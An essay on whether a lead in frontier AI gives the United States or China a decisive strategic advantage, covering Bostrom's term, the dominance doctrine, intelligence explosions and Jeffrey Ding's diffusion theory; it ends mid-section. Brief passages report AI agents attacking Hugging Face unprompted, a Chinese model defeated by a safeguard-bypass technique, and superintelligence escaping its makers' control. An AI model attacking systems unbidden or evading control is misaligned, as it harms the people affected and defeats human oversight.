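# Does a Lead in AI Give the United States or China a Decisive Strategic Advantage?

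## What a decisive advantage means and what it would take

American and Chinese companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The capability lead is the distance between the two countries' best systems, measured in months or in performance. American companies are ahead, by about six months according to 80,000 Hours in *China's AI runs on American chips*, or by two or three months according to the technology executive Alvin Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. American officials want to keep this lead. In remarks that Brookings replayed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States an AI superpower that meant to stay ahead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

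Many policymakers and AI developers expect the leading country to gain lasting dominance over its rivals. Others reply that a technological edge becomes power only through institutions, wide use and sound strategy, and that rivals copy it, adapt to it or resist it. The disagreement depends on what the United States can do with AI some months ahead of China's that it could not do if the two countries were level.

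The clearest answer so far comes from computer security. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human guidance. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to locate and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency has apparently also used the model in offensive cyber operations. Tom's Hardware, in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a Financial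 Times report, based on unnamed sources, that about half a dozen Anthropic employees work inside the NSA to support such operations.

So a lead of a few months let the United States repair its own networks, and perhaps probe foreign ones, with a tool that China lacked. It is less clear how long this advantage lasted. 80,000 Hours expects an equivalent Chinese model within months. Graylin points to benchmarks on which GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells to the public, had already matched Mythos at cyber tasks.

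### Strong and weak senses of "decisive"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz's post for the research group Convergence Analysis on the American case for racing). The technology he had in mind was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Most current writing on the subject also refers to a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans.

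The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that world domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from every existing or future attack. For example, two nuclear powers can each ruin the other without either being dominant. The entry adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more recent definition that also requires the advantage to last, so that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

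Even the American atomic monopoly of 1945 may not have been a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and quickly replenished its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. A third thought that a government facing equal odds of supremacy and destruction would probably decline the gamble, so a decisive advantage also requires the will to use it. These claims cannot be tested. Graylin observes that the monopoly lasted four years.

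Policy writing uses "decisive" and similar terms more loosely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the same year of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalents of Bostrom's term. That is fair for Aschenbrenner, who claims the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Amodei's phrase is weaker on its face, since a country can have robust military superiority over a nuclear power and still be unable to dictate to it. In the Financial Times, *China's own Mythos is coming* uses "decisive" more narrowly, to describe AI models as the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace. Defence Matters identifies the writer as Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official.

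Three of the weaker senses matter for policy. In the first, a lead is decisive if it lets the United States win a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, with losses that Americans would accept. The blog Debate Arguments describes it as conventional wisdom in Washington that China will use its models to invade if America loses its lead. In the second, a lead is decisive if it lets one government coerce the other without fighting. Anthropic's paper comes close to this sense when it predicts that a large American lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing in talks on trade and AI governance. The third sense is lasting economic superiority. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from a self-reinforcing lead.

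The same lead can be decisive in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose that for twelve months only the United States has a model that can break into most military networks. If war over Taiwan began in that year, American operators might cripple Chinese logistics and communications during the opening weeks, and that could settle the campaign. The model would be less useful for coercion, because a threat specific enough to frighten Beijing would also show Chinese engineers what to repair. Twelve months is also a short time to transform an economy, and China would still have its nuclear missiles, so the United States would not be close to world domination. Even the military gain depends on attackers staying ahead of defenders. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, cyberwarfare will matter less than it does now if AI finds and patches flaws before attackers reach them. A country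 that spent twenty years putting ordinary AI to work in every factory and ministry might become far richer than its rival without being able to win a war against it easily in any single year.

### From a lead to lasting dominance

Any claim that a lead is decisive, in any sense of the word, depends on five linked conditions. Each condition is harder to meet in some senses than in others, and critics tend to dispute different conditions.

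(1) A capability lead exists. Few writers deny that the best American models are ahead, but the size of the lead changes quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A country can also lead in one kind of AI race while trailing in another. RAND (2026) describes five related but distinct races, including the race to AGI, the race for military benefit and the race to adopt AI across the economy. Writers also disagree about whether China is racing at all. Mateusz concluded from the evidence available in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications of AI. If so, only the United States is fully competing in the race that the gap in frontier models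 measures.

(2) The lead lasts long enough to use. This depends largely on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. American export controls restrict China's supply of the best chips, and Anthropic believes that tighter controls, together with action against the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Graylin draws the opposite lesson because, by his figures, the gap shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also make a lead harder to hold, since rivals can study and adapt them. The disputes over the size of the American lead and over whether early leads compound both concern this link.

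(3) The leader converts the capability into weapons, output or influence. Economists and political scientists call a technology's spread into use its diffusion, though the word can also mean its spread between countries. Anthropic expects military diffusion to be fast, with new capabilities reaching the field "in weeks, not years". In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

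Conversion time can matter more than the capability lead itself. A country's head start in fielding a capability equals its lead, plus the time its rival needs for conversion, minus the time it needs itself. Graylin reports that American certification of a model for classified military use can take over twelve months. If conversion takes the United States twelve months and China four, a six-month American lead would still put the United States in the field two months after China. If China needed two years, the same lead would become a head start of eighteen months. The Chinese figures are hypothetical, and writers disagree about which country converts faster. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, whereas Ding finds that China is slower than the United States to spread new technology through its economy and to share it between civilian industry and the military.

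(4) The converted capability prevails against a rival that adapts and has nuclear weapons. For Patell and Guest, this means the leader must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race, assumes that the country that reaches AGI under its own control dominates the other in every domain and that no credible second strike exists. The model can show how governments would behave if they believed this, but it provides no evidence that the belief is true.

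Time also matters for this link. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to warn that a country may be unable to modify its deterrent as fast as AI finds ways around it. The leader faces a similar delay if its new weapons also need shipyards. A threatened rival might respond without building submarines, either by attacking before the leader is ready or by handing launch decisions to machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the second option may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The dispute over nuclear deterrence is about this link, as is much of the argument about what past wars show.

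(5) The result lasts. In the strongest version of the thesis, the leader uses its advantage to shut down every other country's AI programme, which removes their means of recovery. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the dominance doctrine and concedes that the winning state might not remain stable at home. Without such a shutdown, time favours defeated or outmatched countries. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install the political order it wanted.

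Modest doubts about each condition add up, because all of the conditions must be met. Someone who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, provided that the earlier ones are met, should put the chance of meeting them all at about one in three. A weaker sense of "decisive" raises the odds by making the last two conditions easier to meet. Winning a war over Taiwan, for example, does not require the leader to disarm China or to rule for a century. A single development could also make several conditions more likely at once, and people who believe in AI dominance usually have one in mind.

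### Today's lead and the lead at self-improvement

That development is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Suppose AI systems take over the research and make it ten times faster. A country that reaches this point six months before its rival will make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival gets there, so the same six-month lead will produce a capability gap ten times as large. This is why Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The Economist argues similarly, in a passage that Security Affairs reproduces in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, that China is probably about a year behind and that the American advantage could become unassailable if American laboratories achieve self-improvement.

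The argument is about who will be ahead on a particular future date, and today's rankings are only indirect evidence of that. Chips, money or stolen model weights could change the order before then. Mateusz points out that no one knows what conditions an intelligence explosion requires or where it would stop, so the factor of ten could as easily be two or a hundred. Anthropic's forecast does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. In its paper, Anthropic rejects the picture of a race with a finish line, but it still expects an advantage in compute to produce better algorithms and then a durable lead.

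### Four positions

Proponents of the dominance doctrine hold that the first country to automate AI research could turn a small lead into military and economic superiority that no rival could overcome. Ding and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", hold that national power will depend on how widely a country uses AI over many years, and much less on who reaches a given capability first. A third camp holds that the advantage depends on armies and governments. For the Modern War Institute at West Point, the question is who can move fastest from concept to fielded capability once everyone has the same ideas. Critics of racing, such as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that if superintelligence did promise decisive military power, a race for it would defeat its own purpose by inviting a rival's attack,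 loss of control over the AI and the concentration of power at home.

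## The case that the leader in AI could dominate its rivals

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect a small lead in AI to grow into domination. They expect that once AI systems take over AI research, a lead of months will become a gap of several generations between the two countries' best systems. The leader would then apply its better systems to cyber operations, weapons design, missile defence and industry, and use the resulting superiority to keep rivals from catching up. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Amodei have each defended parts of this argument, but they differ on how large the lead must be and what the winner should do with it.

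### How months become generations

AI progress now depends partly on how many able researchers a company employs and how fast they work. Amadori and colleagues, who reconstruct the doctrine from its supporters' own texts, explain that this limit would disappear once AI could do most or all of the research. If chips or energy then ran short, AI might ease the shortage by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude, so AI could advance its own development a great deal before progress stalled. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process is starting across the industry.

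In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's lead over the next one with the time AI needs to rise from roughly human ability to far above it. If the rise takes decades, several projects will go through it together and none will be far ahead of the others. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started, because competing projects are usually months or years apart. If it takes an intermediate length of time, either outcome is possible. With a six-month lead and a four-month rise, for example, the leader would have superintelligence two months before its rival reached the human level.

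Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth roughly one to two years, or half to one generation, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that rate, a six-month lead is now worth about a quarter of a generation. If automation made research ten times as fast, the same six months would be worth two and a half generations, more than the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

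The leader's relative advantage grows in this way only if progress is faster than exponential, with each improvement shortening the wait for the next. Under steady exponential growth, a follower six months behind stays six months behind, and the leader's system stays better by the same factor. Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as expecting "exponentially compounding progress" in which any gap could only grow, but exponential progress alone would not widen the relative gap.

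Anthropic once applied similar reasoning to companies. In a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, so the prediction may still come true. But in May 2026 Anthropic said American laboratories led Chinese ones by "at least several months", a lead that rivals could still close.

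### What the leader would do with better systems

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of the military consequences in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each more capable than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, describes a similar acceleration across science, with decades of development happening in years or months.

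His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks in a ground war of a hundred hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

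If AI packs a century of research into a decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 ordinary years, about the gap Leopold Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five. His claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore requires either much faster acceleration or another route to victory. He limits the claim to a rapid intelligence explosion, and he also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough to win before the leader had put them to wide use. For instance, they could shut down enemy forces by hacking, or direct swarms of small drones that threatened to kill every opposing leader.

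With more time, the leader could also build new military systems and a much larger economy. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, which is part of why he thinks nuclear deterrents would fail. Amadori and colleagues add "fog-of-war machines", an idea from RAND, which would leave an enemy unable to trust its own information about the battlefield. Aschenbrenner also finds it plausible that automated labour would raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy becomes nearly fourteen times larger in a decade, compared with about 1.6 times larger at 5 per cent.

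Anthropic makes a more modest version of the same argument. It expects advanced models to speed up research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a widening lead in the other technologies that national security depends on. This version doesn't depend on having a billion automated scientists, and Anthropic gives no date by which the accumulated advantages would let one country dictate to another.

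### Attack or bargain

The leader's dominance would not last if rivals could build the same systems a few months later, so the harshest version of the doctrine has the leader shut down their AI programmes. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In IAPS's outline, the leader interferes with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up an economic and industrial advantage, and military superiority comes "eventually". This sequence makes the argument easier to defend, because at the start the leader would only have to slow China's AI work long enough for its own lead to keep growing, rather than defeat China's armed forces.

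Amodei and Aschenbrenner would rather negotiate. According to Mateusz, most advocates of racing say little about what the United States should do with an advantage, but Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is an exception. Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting these terms than continuing to compete with a stronger opponent. At best, Amodei wrote, this might lead to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

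Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and guarantee not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

Amodei's coalition exists partly to spread democracy, so the Chinese Communist Party might be agreeing to its own removal if it accepted his terms, whereas Aschenbrenner's terms would leave it in power. Under either offer, though, once China had given up the means to resist, nothing but self-restraint would make the coalition keep its promises. A Chinese government that foresaw this might prefer to keep competing even while behind.

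### What the argument takes for granted

The largest premise is that people can control a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues use this premise to distinguish the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine. Both camps expect AI to improve quickly and overwhelm any human opposition, but they disagree about whether it will do what its operators want. If it does not, the first country to build it gains nothing, and IAPS points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could disempower both the United States and China. When OpenAI set itself four years to solve this problem, it conceded that success was not guaranteed.

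A leader must also keep its discoveries secret. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms. It could also steal the trained weights of an automated researcher and use them to start its own intelligence explosion. If China then took fewer precautions, it might overtake the United States. In his account, an American lead at the critical moment is worth little unless the laboratories are already secure.

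The argument, as Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it, also tacitly assumes that an AI developer's advantage would pass to its country. It begins with "the first actor" to develop sufficiently advanced AI and ends with "the leading superpower" neutralising its adversaries. In the United States, the first actor would probably be a company. For the country to gain the advantage, the company would have to hand over the system or operate it on the government's behalf, and the armed forces would have to trust the system enough to act on its advice. All of this would have to happen before the lead ran out, perhaps within a few months.

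Mateusz separates four propositions that advocates of racing tend to defend as a single claim: (1) it is possible in principle to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, (2) the United States can build it soon enough to justify the cost, (3) American hegemony would be a good thing, and (4) racing remains the best plan even after China reacts to it. Most of the public argument is about the fourth, and participants take the first three as given. A reader could accept that such an AI is possible and still think the United States has no practical way to build it before China responds.

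### The fear of a Chinese lead

Advocates of staying ahead often treat three claims as one: that an American lead would be decisive, that a Chinese lead would be intolerable, and that a lead gives more time for safety work. Someone who doubts that the United States could ever use AI to dominate China can still fear what China would do with better AI, or want that extra time to work on safety.

Fear of a Chinese lead is now prominent in official statements. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a report on Senator Jim Banks' website, quotes Bessent as saying America's "biggest risk" on AI is that China might get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American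 companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Anthropic's *2028* presents the danger as a choice between two futures. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and secures a lead of 12 to 24 months, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that Americans have in 2028. Its advantage attracts allies and top scientists to the United States, which extends the lead further.

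In the second future, the United States leaves the loopholes open. China quickly adopts AI across its economy and armed forces, and its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure across most of the world. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap Chinese models for much of the developing world. Anthropic warns in its introduction to the paper of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones.

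In Anthropic's bad outcome, the United States has the better models but gains no security advantage from them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Anthropic also accepts part of Jeffrey Ding's argument that wide use matters, since China does well in this scenario by adopting slightly worse systems faster. Anthropic still ranks model intelligence as the most important of four fronts, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience.

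Some reasons to fear a Chinese lead would apply even if China could not dominate its rivals. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that dependence. This could happen inside China, and in countries that buy Chinese systems, whatever the military balance. Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The test is good evidence about misuse but provides little about whether a more powerful system would escape its developers' control.

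In ChinAI, Ding says it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression will take root around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He compares this reasoning to the earlier belief that the internet would make countries democratic, and he expects that Chinese technology will not make governments more likely to embrace repression if they haven't already. His argument is stronger for exports than for China itself, where the government already uses AI for large-scale surveillance.

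### Whether better models lead to domination

The military reason for fearing a Chinese lead depends on the dominance argument. If better models could not enable the United States to dominate China, some other difference between the countries must explain how such models could enable China to dominate the United States. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes Amodei for leaving out this explanation. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei goes directly from China's authoritarian government and a possible Chinese lead to Chinese military domination, which competitive debaters would call an "incomplete link chain".

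Bauschard first asks what China would lead in, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. Even then, the capability would have to work reliably outside a benchmark, survive countermeasures and last beyond the next model release. A country whose models score higher on tests would also still need minerals, components, energy, factories and trained units to use drones.

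Anthropic can answer part of this with the example of its Mythos model. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to find and combine flaws in critical American infrastructure. This example gives a specific capability, target and method. Bauschard's point about factories does not apply to it, because a cyberattack needs little hardware beyond the computers that run the model. Ding is not convinced, even in this case, that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He notes that when engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tested its systems with Mythos, they found many of them fairly well protected.

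Aschenbrenner also addresses factories, expecting robots to build more robots until the leader can outproduce everyone. He therefore supplies the links that Bauschard finds missing in Amodei, but each is a forecast. The cyber link has the best support, but the evidence supports only access to a rival's networks and perhaps a period of disruption. To dominate its rivals, the leader would still need either the industrial explosion or AI systems far more capable than any that exist.

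Amodei's choice of drones points to a difference in manufacturing that could support his claim. Astral Codex Ten judges that China already outdoes the United States in most forms of advanced manufacturing. If so, an equally good model might be worth more to China in a drone war, because China could build more of what the model designed. In a January 2025 post that Ding quotes, Amodei similarly argued that even at parity in AI, China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. Ding, who finds China slow to spread new technology, replies that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share. If Amodei is right about Chinese industry, he has good reason to fear a Chinese lead, but an American lead is less likely to be decisive.

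Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei allows that Chinese systems might go wrong and argues that they would serve Beijing if they did not. His confidence in American companies is a harder problem for his argument. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and he adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

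### Buying time for safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would let developers slow down to work on safety. During an intelligence explosion, they might need to stop for six months to check that their systems were safe, or move a large share of their compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. They could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead, he writes, they would have "no margin at all". Anthropic argues that close competition also pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

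This argument has become central to Amodei's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls on developers to slow down enough to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he also wants to keep that lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

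The extra year or two that Amodei wants is about as long as the lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028. But any time a country spends on safety shortens its lead. If the United States had an 18-month lead and spent 12 months on safety, it would be six months ahead. If it spent all 18, the two countries would reach superintelligence at the same time. So the more firmly people believe that a few months could decide the contest, the less reason they have to give up any of that lead for safety.

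In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found this reluctance in Washington. Several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down, but no one could tell her how far ahead would be enough. To her, American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better, in which case the time for safety would never arrive.

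If American AI companies slowed down, their lead over China might shrink less than policymakers in Washington fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. They learn from published research, buy training materials cheaply once American companies have finished with them, and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that distillation is worth about six and a half months of progress. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh material, and the balance between them might hardly change.

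The estimate rests on scarce evidence, and ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American compute or automated research to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Holding back finished models also does not slow capability growth inside the laboratories. It would give companies more time to test a model before the public could misuse it, but it would not protect them from an accident with a system still in development.

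Ding questions whether a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams keep their progress private, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability and reduce it at higher ones. This finding is about the number of competitors, so it applies only indirectly to how far one leads another.

His more practical worry is that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. Amodei wants that cooperation too, since the last of his three steps is global coordination. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", while the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI. Beijing would probably object to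 chip controls whatever reason Washington gave, so its reaction is weak evidence that the controls make an agreement impossible.

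## The case that wide use matters more than being first

Jeffrey Ding judges the contest by how many ordinary businesses use AI, rather than by the best model each country has, which is the measure used in the dominance doctrine. He expects the result to take decades to appear. His theory is about economic superiority. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony dealt mainly with which country could sustain faster growth, and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. He could therefore be right about growth even if Aschenbrenner were right about a sudden military breakthrough.

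### Two theories of industrial revolutions

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, is used in many industries and needs further inventions in those industries to deliver its benefits. Electricity is the standard example. Ding explains in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that it raised productivity through better power generation, reorganised factories and new household appliances such as washing machines.

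An older theory holds that power goes to the country that dominates the leading sectors of its time, the fast-growing new industries such as cotton textiles or chemicals. In this view, the country that makes the breakthroughs first gains a near-monopoly, which makes it the leading economy. Governments that believe this spend heavily on research, train a small elite of experts and try to stop their best inventions from leaking abroad.

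In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that lasting leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its industries, even if others invented it. He thinks this depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills. In a Sinica podcast interview (Kuo 2025, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*), Ding said that what matters is how well a country connects its Silicon Valleys to its Iowa Cities, a reference to his hometown.

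Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. Both predict that Britain would win the first, because it led in textiles and steam engines as well as in the general use of machinery. They differ only on the cause. According to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures. Factories in many industries could then find people who knew how to install and run machines.

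The theories predict different winners of the Second Industrial Revolution, from 1870 to 1914. The leading-sector theory favours Germany, which had the most celebrated chemists and a dominant chemical industry, but the United States won. According to a New Yorker article quoted by Ding's publisher, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. Ding attributes the American rise largely to machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts and which spread to almost every branch of industry.

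The third case is the computer. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and according to the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. Ding finds that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. American universities produced computer science graduates, and American companies could hire software engineers from around the world, while Japan relied mostly on its own.

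The argument relies heavily on Japan, a clear example of a country that won the leading sectors and still did not overtake the United States. David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a real challenger, with an economy that reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s. China's economy is now about 65 per cent the size of America's.

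Ding's figures rebut the claim that Japan was never a serious rival, but they don't rule out Kang's explanation. Japan had about half the American population, so however well it used computers, it would have needed about twice the American output per person to have the larger economy. The case is better evidence about productivity, which Ding says he wants to explain, than about which country ends up with more total power.

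The theory also identifies good institutions mostly in hindsight. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also among the reviewers, wanted Ding to specify in advance which kinds of training work, and he concedes that he does not. The form of training has changed each time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, so anyone applying the theory to a current contest has to guess which institutions will matter.

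### Why Ding expects the United States to win slowly

Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can recognise a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy, but there are fairly good early signs that AI is one. Ding cites a study of job advertisements which found that machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a short lead in inventing it is worth little to the economy. Six months is less than 2 per cent of a thirty-year process. Suppose one country's model raises output by 20 per cent wherever people use it, but only a tenth of the economy uses it. That country gains 2 per cent overall. A rival whose model raises output by only 10 per cent, but is used in half of its economy, gains 5 per cent.

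Ding does not conclude that China will win, because he thinks it has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and 1960s, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. One comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. In 1969 the CIA concluded that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as that of the United States or Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed soon afterwards.

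Ding's evidence on China comes from older digital technologies and from engineering education. China ranked 83rd on a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. The gap in cloud computing already existed in 2018, when more than 85 per cent of American firms used it. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. Ding also found that 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China could train average AI engineers in 2020–21.

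Nearly all of these figures predate ChatGPT. The university count is also a loose measure of teaching, since a university qualifies if one of its researchers has published one paper at a leading AI conference. A college could train hundreds of competent engineers without meeting that test. The Soviet comparison also has a weakness, because Soviet factories worked to a plan and had little reason to compete with one another, whereas Chinese technology companies compete so fiercely on price that regulators have repeatedly told them to stop.

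In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding still held that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI. He added that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for subscriptions to language models, which gives Chinese developers less reason to invest. This is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it seems, because a company can run a Chinese open-weight model without a subscription. Ding worries more about the United States damaging its own position by restricting foreign students and cutting support for higher education, since foreign talent was one of its main advantages over Japan.

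### Kahl's split outcome

Colin Kahl, who oversaw policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, agrees with Ding that a country does not win just by building a better model first, but disagrees about which country is ahead in using AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides the contest into four parts: building the best models, controlling chips and data centres, setting the technologies and standards that the rest of the world uses, and putting AI into physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons.

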